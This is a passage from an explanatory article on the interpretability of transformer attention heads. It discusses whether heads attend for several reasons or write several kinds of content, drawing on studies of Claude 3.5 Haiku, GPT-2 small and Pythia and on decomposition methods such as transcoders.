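Rhyme and exact repetition could count as two reasons for attending, or the head might be finding what followed a similar-sounding word in both cases, since a repeated word sounds the same as its first occurrence. Luger and colleagues describe the head as doing induction on features instead of tokens. They found other heads that match words across languages, antonyms, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. These matches are spread over several heads, so they don't show that any one head attends for unrelated reasons.

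The answer-selection head is a more serious candidate. It copies content from the token it attends to in every example that Luger and colleagues examined, but the features behind its attention differ:

| Text | At the destination | At the source |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | About to give an answer | Correct answer |
| Sentiment classification | About to produce the content marked as relevant | Content relevant to the classification |
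| Dialogue between two speakers | About to produce the content marked as relevant | Content relevant to the dialogue |

The sets of features don't overlap. For instance, the query feature for multiple choice is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. If these are separate reasons for the head to attend, the head is QK-polysemantic and OV-monosemantic.

Kamath and colleagues had already tested the multiple-choice match in 2025. When they weakened the "correct answer" feature in the right option's keys and strengthened it in a wrong option's keys, the model's answer changed. This is evidence for the match's role in that task, but not in the others.

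Luger and colleagues suspect that in all three matches, the head finds content that earlier layers have marked as relevant to what comes next. Their main evidence is that W_K maps many key features unrelated to multiple choice close to "correct answer", as described earlier. W_Q brings query features together in a similar way. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features most closely related to a year feature are all about years.

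If the head can't distinguish these key features, a multiple-choice query should also match a relevant passage in another kind of text, even if the two never occur together naturally. Researchers could test this by inserting the multiple-choice query into a sentiment text. A strong match would support the single template, and a weak one would suggest separate reasons for attending.

Luger and colleagues are not fully convinced themselves, partly because they analysed only a handful of examples.

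A post on the forum LessWrong, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, raises a different doubt. If the options come before the question, the model can't mark the correct one while processing them because it hasn't yet processed the question. Three Llama models still answered at least 90% of the tested questions correctly whether the question or the options came first, and nearly the same heads contributed most to the right answer in both orders.

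These heads may use different matches in the two orders, or a broader match in which the query carries most of the information, as Lieberum and colleagues found in Chinchilla. The post does not analyse the queries and keys of the heads it lists, and Claude 3.5 Haiku may work differently. The results still suggest that a "correct answer" feature does not fully explain how heads find answers.

### One place to read, two signals to write

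The most detailed evidence for the opposite combination comes from the sentences about Mary and John. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small attend from the final token to the second mention of the repeated name, with an average weight of 0.51. Wang and colleagues call them *S-inhibition heads* because their output makes the later name-copying heads attend less to the subject (S) of the sentence. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they shift the name-copying heads' attention from "John" to "Mary".

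These heads write two signals that have this effect. The *token signal* identifies the repeated name, and the *position signal* indicates where that name first appeared. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. For example, swapping "Mary" and "John" at the start reverses the position signal but leaves the repeated name the same. Other alterations made the token signal point to an unrelated name or to "Mary". The table gives the logit difference on the original sentences after each replacement. A negative number means the model prefers the wrong name.

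| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these numbers well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. T is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the reversed one. The position signal matters more than twice as much as the token signal, and reversing the position signal alone changes the model's answer.

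The S-inhibition heads hardly attend to the first mention, so they can't read its position directly. Earlier heads copy that information to the second mention, where the S-inhibition heads read it through their values. When Wang and colleagues used path patching on the queries, keys and values separately, the values had the largest effect, the keys had a smaller effect, and the queries had no significant effect. This is what one would expect if the heads read the same place in each sentence and the important difference is in the information there.

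Wang and colleagues expected the position signal to represent mainly the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name, and found that adding a longer opening to the sentence made almost no difference. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues found that the signal is better described by whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". They removed sparse autoencoder features one at a time from the output of layer 5, which feeds the S-inhibition heads, and the three features that mattered most all concerned this distinction.

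Kissane and colleagues then tested this idea without the autoencoder by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention with outputs from altered prompts. In one set, they changed the names and added text at the start and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its average logit difference, relative to setting those outputs to zero. In another set, they changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model kept 43%. The signal therefore depends heavily on "and", not merely on which name came first. However, they measured the signal in the input to the S-inhibition heads, not in the output of those heads.

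A head that writes two signals isn't necessarily OV-polysemantic. In ordinary sentences of this type, the heads write both signals at once, and both help later heads avoid the same name. By the earlier definition, this is closer to one compound output than to unrelated content. The experiment shows that each signal can work when the other is missing or wrong, but a strong case for two kinds of content would require natural texts in which the heads write one signal without the other.

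It is also unclear whether the heads attend for a single reason. Every sentence came from a small set of templates in which one name repeats, so the heads had little else to match on. Wang and colleagues say they don't understand what produces the attention.

They did try one variation, in which an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" came between the two mentions of "John", so that both names appeared twice. The S-inhibition heads then attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. This suggests that the heads respond to repeated names in general, but it doesn't show what they attend to in code, poetry or text without names. Their role in these sentences may be one case of a broader rule, as head 10.7's turned out to be.

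### Mixed on both sides

The line-width head in Claude 3.5 Haiku remains the clearest example of a head that is polysemantic on both the query-key and output-value sides. It connects the two parts of a year, the fragments of a long word, and successive line breaks. Luger and colleagues classified most of the examples they saw under one of these three behaviours. They found the head without much searching and expect to find more like it.

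To test whether the behaviours look different inside the head, the researchers chose the token pairs for which the head's output was largest. For each pair, they collected the query, the key and the output contribution a(t,s) W_OV x_s. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For all three types of vector, the behaviours formed separate clusters within the first few directions. The researchers had labelled the behaviours using simple rules about the tokens, so the labels did not depend on the clusters.

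Clusters are a useful hint, but the directions that vary most don't necessarily affect the head's attention. Suppose year keys are (10, 1), line-break keys are (−10, 1), and every query is (0, 4). The keys form two distant clusters that look like two separate matches, but there is only one match, because the first entry of every query is 0 and all the scores are therefore 4.

PCA can also miss a difference that matters. Suppose the first entry varies widely across keys, while the second is 0.1 for one kind of token and −0.1 for another. A query of (0, 40) gives scores of 4 and −4, so the head attends to the first kind and not the second. The main PCA direction follows the first entry and shows a single cloud. So the absence of clusters in the answer-selection head's queries, keys and outputs doesn't prove that the head has one purpose.

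Even a head that only copied what it read would write different vectors for "1", a word fragment and a line break, so its outputs could form three clusters even though it followed one rule. Showing that W_OV has several functions therefore requires evidence about what later layers use in each case. For line breaks, the head works with character-counting heads in the previous layer to calculate the width of the line, which is more specific than copying. Luger and colleagues say much less about how the model uses the output for years and word fragments.

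The evidence is stronger on the query-key side. When the text contains a year, a feature for "1" at the source matches a feature for the particular three digits at the destination, which has nothing to do with line breaks. This behaviour is not fully understood, since neither the attention patterns nor the feature matches revealed that strong attention stops at the year 1986. The researchers consider splitting the head into simpler ones a more direct test of polysemanticity than clustering.

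Other researchers can now look for similar heads in open models. In June 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the insides of language models.

### An unsettled case

Analysis of another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku made progress but did not settle whether the head is mixed. Its strongest queries and keys are mostly places, with some people and sports teams. At first, Luger and colleagues could not see which relation it followed. It attended to Jason Kidd from the Knicks, a basketball team, but not from the Nets, the team for which he is better known.

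They wrote sentences to test the opposite relation, in which the head attends to whatever does *not* belong. The head attended from "Madrid" in "Real Madrid" to Messi, who never played for the club, instead of to Modrić, who did. They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed that all were in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

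The queries and keys showed the same relation. After subtracting averages, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between countries' queries and cities' keys. It averaged −0.47 for a country's own cities and about 0 for foreign ones. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so W_Q and W_K reverse the sign. The researchers call this *same-set suppression*. The mechanism resembles that of the discordance heads, which also attend when two things don't match.

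The head's behaviour on ordinary text is harder to explain. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The largest feature match was between an Ivory Coast feature at the destination token and a Zambia feature at the source token. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written Zambia features at "a", which a plot of the attention pattern alone could not show.

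To test the explanation, the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with other places. Attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08 with "Zambia" and to 0.10 with the Zambian capital, Lusaka. The median for the other African countries was 0.27. This fits same-set suppression, but the gap between 0.27 and 0.87 suggests something else about Ivory Coast also matters.

Many other examples fit the rule less well. Some don't involve places, and in others the head attends between places in the same region, with no obvious outsider. A broader version may cover these cases, or something else may also make the head attend. The experiments concern only where the head reads. Without a comparable account of what it writes, researchers can't place the head in any of the four combinations.

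## Whether reasons and contents come in matched pairs

The line-width head attends for several reasons and seems to write several kinds of content. Such a head may be a bundle of smaller heads that share one set of weights, each with its own reason and content. Researchers could then separate the smaller heads and describe each one briefly. Alternatively, the reasons and contents may be mixed independently, so that any kind of content can go with any reason. The head would then have no such parts, and its shortest description would be a list of reasons and a separate list of contents.

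The output of W_OV depends only on the source token's vector, not on why the head attended to that token. Reasons and contents can therefore match only if different reasons lead the head to source tokens with different features. This is plausible for the line-width head, which attends to "1" when processing a year and to an earlier line break when processing line widths. The toy head matches ingredients with dishes and judges with courts, and it writes "French" and "plural". Its reasons and contents don't match, because both dishes and courts can be French or plural.

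### A penalty that splits bundles

Jermyn and colleagues tried to replace a trained attention layer with a much wider one, whose many simple heads would reproduce the original layer's output. Many different sets of heads could do this, so they needed a measure of simplicity. They used the penalty described earlier, the product of the nuclear norms of W_QK and W_OV raised to a power β between 1/2 and 1.

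The table gives some costs for β = 0.75. A simple rule here has one match and one mapping, both of strength 1.

| What the head does | Cost as one head | Cost when divided |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated simple rules | (2 × 2)^0.75 = 2.83 | Two heads at 1 each: 2 |
| An induction rule with a W_QK norm of 4 and a W_OV norm of 8 | (4 × 8)^0.75 = 13.5 | Eight heads that each write one direction: 8 × 4^0.75 = 22.6 |
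| Two reasons and two kinds of content, in all four combinations | (2 × 2)^0.75 = 2.83 | One head per combination: 4 |

As in the earlier calculation, the penalty is lower when unrelated rules are separated and when induction is kept whole. Here, splitting induction would raise the penalty because each of the eight pieces would still need the full match. Jermyn and colleagues expect the penalty to keep induction whole when matching and copying use mostly separate subspaces.

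These two cases also explain why β must be between 1/2 and 1. N unrelated simple rules have a total penalty of N^(2β) in one head and N in separate heads, so splitting them lowers the penalty only if β is above 1/2. Cutting the induction head into M equal pieces that each write one direction multiplies its penalty by M^(1−β), so it raises the penalty only if β is below 1.

The last row is an independently mixed head. Its norms are the same as those of the two unrelated rules, but no set of heads with a lower penalty can replace it. Even two heads that each attend for one reason and write both kinds of content would have a total penalty of 2 × 2^0.75 = 3.36. The penalty therefore favors splitting a bundle into separate heads, but not splitting an independently mixed head.

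Jermyn and colleagues did not get far enough to apply this test to real heads at scale. Some heads in their replacement layer implemented specific skip-trigrams and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. They think the most likely cause is poorly tuned training, which was hard to fix because the method had many settings and no clear measure for comparing them.

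### Learning where and what together

They then turned to multi-token transcoders, which borrow the attention patterns of the original heads and so don't have to learn any matches. A transcoder's output is

output at t = Σ_i w_i Σ_s Σ_h c_(i,h) a_h(t,s) f_i(x_s)

Here f_i(x_s) is the activation of feature i at source s, and w_i is the direction in which the feature writes. c_(i,h) is the feature's weight on the attention pattern of head h, and it can be negative. An extra pattern, in which every token attends only to itself, lets a feature compute something without moving it to another token. Training adjusts f_i, c_(i,h) and w_i together to reproduce the layer's output with few active features.

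If what the heads move had nothing to do with where they move it, learning the two together should bring no benefit. Ordinary SAE features, sent through the same heads, should do about as well. Jermyn and colleagues made two comparisons of this kind:

- They sent each SAE feature through whichever single head moved it most in a given text. The transcoder's features looked somewhat cleaner, but not by much. The comparison isn't quite even, because the SAE features could use only one head at a time but could switch heads from text to text.
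- They trained an encoder as part of an ordinary SAE and then trained a second decoder to predict the attention layer from the same features, with one head per feature. Compared with single-head transcoders that had learned their own features, this model did slightly better when very few features were active and the error was high. Elsewhere it did about as well or substantially worse. Its features were also harder to interpret, and many attended broadly or were polysemantic.

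They conclude that where information moves and what moves are "likely coupled", but ask readers to treat these results like a colleague's preliminary findings at a lab meeting.

The second comparison has another possible explanation. An SAE has to represent everything in the residual stream, including much that no head moves, while a transcoder can devote all its features to what the heads do move. A transcoder would therefore have an advantage over SAE features even if every head read the same directions whatever its reason for attending, in which case reasons and contents would be unrelated. A better baseline would learn what the heads move but not which heads move it.

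When Jermyn and colleagues grouped features with similar mixtures of attention patterns, many of the groups had a recognisable theme. One seemed to predict delimiters, another tracked the current token's place in its sentence, and a third performed induction in computer code. If content were unrelated to where a head reads, we would expect the groups to be more random. But people interpret a feature partly by where it attends, so some themes may reflect the shared attention pattern more than any similarity in content.

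The sizes of these groups follow the smooth power law described earlier. If reasons and contents come in pairs, a typical pair may therefore have one reason and a range of content anywhere from narrow to broad.

The pairs also don't seem to correspond to single heads. When Jermyn and colleagues tied each transcoder feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Some increase is expected, because a feature tied to one head has less freedom. But the restricted features also attended more often between tokens with no apparent connection, which suggests that single heads were the wrong units. The right units may even span layers. An SAE trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed only about half as many active features as two separate SAEs.

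All this evidence shows where the model attends but not why. A transcoder takes its attention patterns from the model, so it can't distinguish between two reasons for attending to the same token. The same team tried to find the reasons using QK diagonalization, but that work stalled.

### One feature doing both jobs

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues' rules for GPT-2 small include the matches that the transcoders leave out. A typical rule has the form

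[source feature] … [destination feature] → output feature

as in "[If] … [then]", which activates one output feature in the first layer. The rule contains only one source feature, so that feature has to attract the attention and also supply the content. In this sense, Friedman and colleagues assume matched pairs.

Their search for rules depends on this assumption. Their SAE has 24,576 features, so each output feature could have more than 600 million rules. They first keep the 100 source features that most strongly promote the output feature through W_OV. For each of these, they keep the 100 destination features that match it most strongly through W_QK, leaving 10,000 candidates. They then rank the candidates either by their weights or by a gradient, which estimates how much the output feature would change if the match were slightly stronger. The first step probably removes source features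 that only attract attention.

If such features usually determined where heads attend, we might expect the rules to fail, but they described most output features well. Choosing rules by gradient gave higher recall with fewer rules than choosing them by weight, but lower precision.

However, the test was too lenient to confirm the pairing. A rule predicts that the output feature will be active whenever its destination feature is active and its source feature occurs anywhere earlier in the text, regardless of where the head attends. The rule for "If" and "then" would therefore succeed even if the head had found "If" by its position and copied its meaning. Friedman and colleagues also acknowledge that the test favours recall over precision, because their negative examples were random texts that rarely resembled the positive ones. A rule that was too broad would therefore lose little of its score.

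Friedman and colleagues give one example that doesn't fit this pairing. It is the output feature for web addresses, which "twitter" suppresses by drawing attention away from "://". The weights in the first layer are:

| Source feature | Match with "com" | Effect on the output feature |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| "twitter" | 0.097 | −0.007 |

"Twitter" matches "com" more strongly than "://" does, but contributes almost nothing to this output feature. The match is therefore a reason for attention with no corresponding content in this output feature, though W_OV may write something else for "twitter".

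Distractors like this are common. Friedman and colleagues found them for more than a quarter of output features even in the first layer, and for a larger share in later layers. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that contained a rule's two features also contained its distractor. To check that distractors cause the suppression, the researchers added one to four copies of a distractor word to the start of texts. The output feature became less active as they added more copies.

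Even if every kind of content has its own reason, the pairs in a head aren't entirely independent. Because they share a softmax, a strong match for one pair weakens what the others write.

### Decompositions with fewer pairs built in

The transcoders and the rules both build some pairing into their units, while two other methods build in less. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced attention layers with thousands of small units that share query-key weights in groups. Bushnaq and colleagues split W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O separately into rank-one pieces before looking at which pieces the model needs at the same time.

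| Method | Query-key side | Output-value side |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token transcoder | A mixture of the original attention patterns for each feature | One direction written per feature |
| Low-Rank Sparse Attention, Pythia-160M | 96 new sets of matching weights per layer, each with 64 dimensions | About 6,000 units per layer, each reading and writing one direction |
| Low-Rank Sparse Attention, Llama-3.1-8B | 256 new sets of matching weights per layer, each with 128 dimensions | About 32,000 units per layer, each reading and writing one direction |
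| Parameter decomposition, one layer of a small model | 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces | 226 value pieces and 97 output pieces |

#### Shared matching weights

Low-Rank Sparse Attention allows only the most active units to write at each token, 64 in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each unit has one direction of content but shares a full-sized W_QK with 63 or 127 others. He and colleagues would have preferred to give each unit a simple match of its own. With the same number of parameters, however, reconstruction became much worse when the query-key dimension fell below that of the original heads, or when a layer had fewer sets of query-key weights than original heads. They suggest that single units may need matches with many dimensions, as induction does.

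Units that share query-key weights (W_QK) often have related but distinct functions. For example, they might attend by one rule and write a family of related contents. But in some groups, He and colleagues could see no clear connection between the units. Such a group may attend for one reason and write unrelated things, or its W_QK may contain several reasons, each of which goes with some of the units. The method can't distinguish these two cases because it doesn't break W_QK down further.

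They also tested whether the replacement needs new matching weights. Learning these weights from scratch left 11.3% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained, while keeping the original heads' W_QK fixed left 12.4%. This small difference gives little reason to think that the original matches have to be split up.

Like the transcoders, the new units often cross the boundaries between heads. He et al. counted how many of Pythia-160M's original heads it took to account for at least 90% of each unit. One head was enough for about half the units, two for another quarter, and the rest took three or more. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they say that only about a quarter of units span several heads. One unit that performs induction only for "you" comes almost equally from two induction heads in layer 5, so this split may mean only that the two heads do the same job.

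#### Separate pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues found far more value and output pieces than query and key pieces in the layer they studied most closely. If every reason had exactly one kind of content, we might expect the two numbers to be similar. These counts depend less on the researchers' choices than the size of a dictionary does. When they varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, the whole model still used between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of features that transcoders used grew roughly in line with the number available.

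But rank-one pieces are not the same as reasons or contents. Fifteen query pieces and 48 key pieces can form 720 different matches, and a single copying rule may need dozens of value pieces. In some decompositions, a single piece also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when its input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative, much like the earlier example of a rank-one W_QK with two reasons for attending. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty on how often each piece is needed, which favors splitting such pieces.

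The combinations of pieces are more informative than the counts. One query piece is needed on almost every token. It directs attention to the most recent tokens when combined with one key piece, and to earlier punctuation, brackets and line breaks when combined with another. The model often needs at least 17 value pieces on the same tokens as this second key piece. The two key pieces for "it" and "there", which a linking verb attends back to, go with four value pieces, one of which is also among the 17.

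This is some evidence against strict pairs, because the same value piece accompanies attention to punctuation and to "it". It isn't conclusive, since the layer has six heads and most pieces have weight in all of them, so the value piece may act in one head when the token is a comma and in another when the token is "it".

Attention to recent tokens gives a clearer case of one reason with several contents. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece behind this attention, it fell sharply in every head where it had been strong. Yet these heads seem to read mostly different parts of the residual stream, overlapping about as much as random matrices would, or slightly less. The researchers suggest that the model uses several heads to carry more information from recent tokens than one head could, but they describe this evidence as weak.

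The decomposition also loses much of the model's performance. When the researchers kept only the pieces marked as needed at each token, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. Some of the lost performance may depend on combinations of reason and content that the decomposition failed to capture.

### Content wider than one direction

All these methods use small units on the output-value side, so they break up behaviours such as copying, as Luger and colleagues object. In Pythia-160M, for example, He and colleagues found separate induction units for "you", "ve", surnames and abbreviations, and others for induction in Italian or after "and" and "with".

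A single rule, "copy what came next last time", might cover all of these units, even if each has its own match and its own content and so looks like strong evidence for matched pairs. Units with only one direction of content therefore tend to exaggerate the number of pairs. The penalty used by Jermyn and colleagues avoids this, at least in principle, because it does not split a general rule into separate units.

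Although some units may need nearly the full head dimension, Luger and colleagues think two to six dimensions may be enough for most. People could probably interpret units of that size, since researchers have already interpreted features about as large. Luger and colleagues suggest trying the existing methods on a few early-layer heads whose behaviour is clear, where mistakes would be easy to see.

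### Splitting one head

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues also proposed a more direct test as work they would like to see. Researchers would take a polysemantic head such as the line-width head, find weights for three new heads (one each for years, word fragments and line breaks), and check whether the new heads' outputs add up to the original's. Luger and colleagues expect a good decomposition to split the line-width head into three but leave the answer-selection head as a single unit of high rank.

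The new heads have to isolate the behaviours as well as add up to the right output. Three copies of the original head, each with a third of its W_OV, would produce that output exactly when summed, but each copy would still mix the behaviours.

The output-value side is easy to divide. If W_OV is the sum of a part that reads "1", a part that reads word fragments and a part that reads line breaks, each new head can take one part and keep the whole of W_QK. The outputs add up exactly, because all three heads have the same attention pattern. Each new head writes something only when it reads its own kind of token, so by the earlier definition it could even count as having one reason for attending. But its W_QK is as complicated as before. If each behaviour is a simple rule, the penalty with β = 0.75 is

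- (3 × 3)^0.75 = 5.2 for the original head
- 3 × (3 × 1)^0.75 = 6.8 for three heads that keep the whole W_QK
- 3 for three heads that each have one match and one mapping

so dividing only the content makes matters worse.

Dividing W_QK is harder because each new head has a softmax of its own. Take the earlier toy head that writes u_m for a dish and u_c for a court. If the destination is "Rice" and the text mentions both a dish and a court, each receives 0.49 of the attention, and the head writes

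0.49 u_m + 0.49 u_c

Two separate heads would not compete. Each would give 0.93 of its attention to its own match, and together they would write

0.93 u_m + 0.93 u_c

which is nearly twice as much. The head is a bundle by any reasonable standard, but the obvious pieces don't reproduce it here.

The line-width head should avoid this problem, since no destination token is both a year and a line break, but it may still have a milder one. At a line break, the original head gives nearly all its attention to an earlier line break. The new head for years would have no match there, so it would spread its attention over the whole text and might write a little about any "1" in it. To attend without writing anything, it would need a default match, such as the first token of the text.

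If the test succeeded on texts the researchers had not used to find the weights, it would be good evidence that the line-width head is a bundle. Failure would be harder to interpret because, as Luger and colleagues point out, each behaviour may belong to a unit that several heads implement together, in which case no division of a single head would give complete pieces.

The successor head in Pythia-1.4B would be a harder case. "14" and "Defense" are different enough for W_OV to treat them separately, so succession and acronyms look like matched pairs. But "First" in "the First Limited Corporation" could lead to either "Second" or "FLC". If W_OV maps "First" to both, the head writes both whenever it attends to "First", regardless of why it attends. Two separate heads could respond to different destinations and write only the output needed. They might then predict the text better than the original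 head, and so fail to reproduce its behavior.
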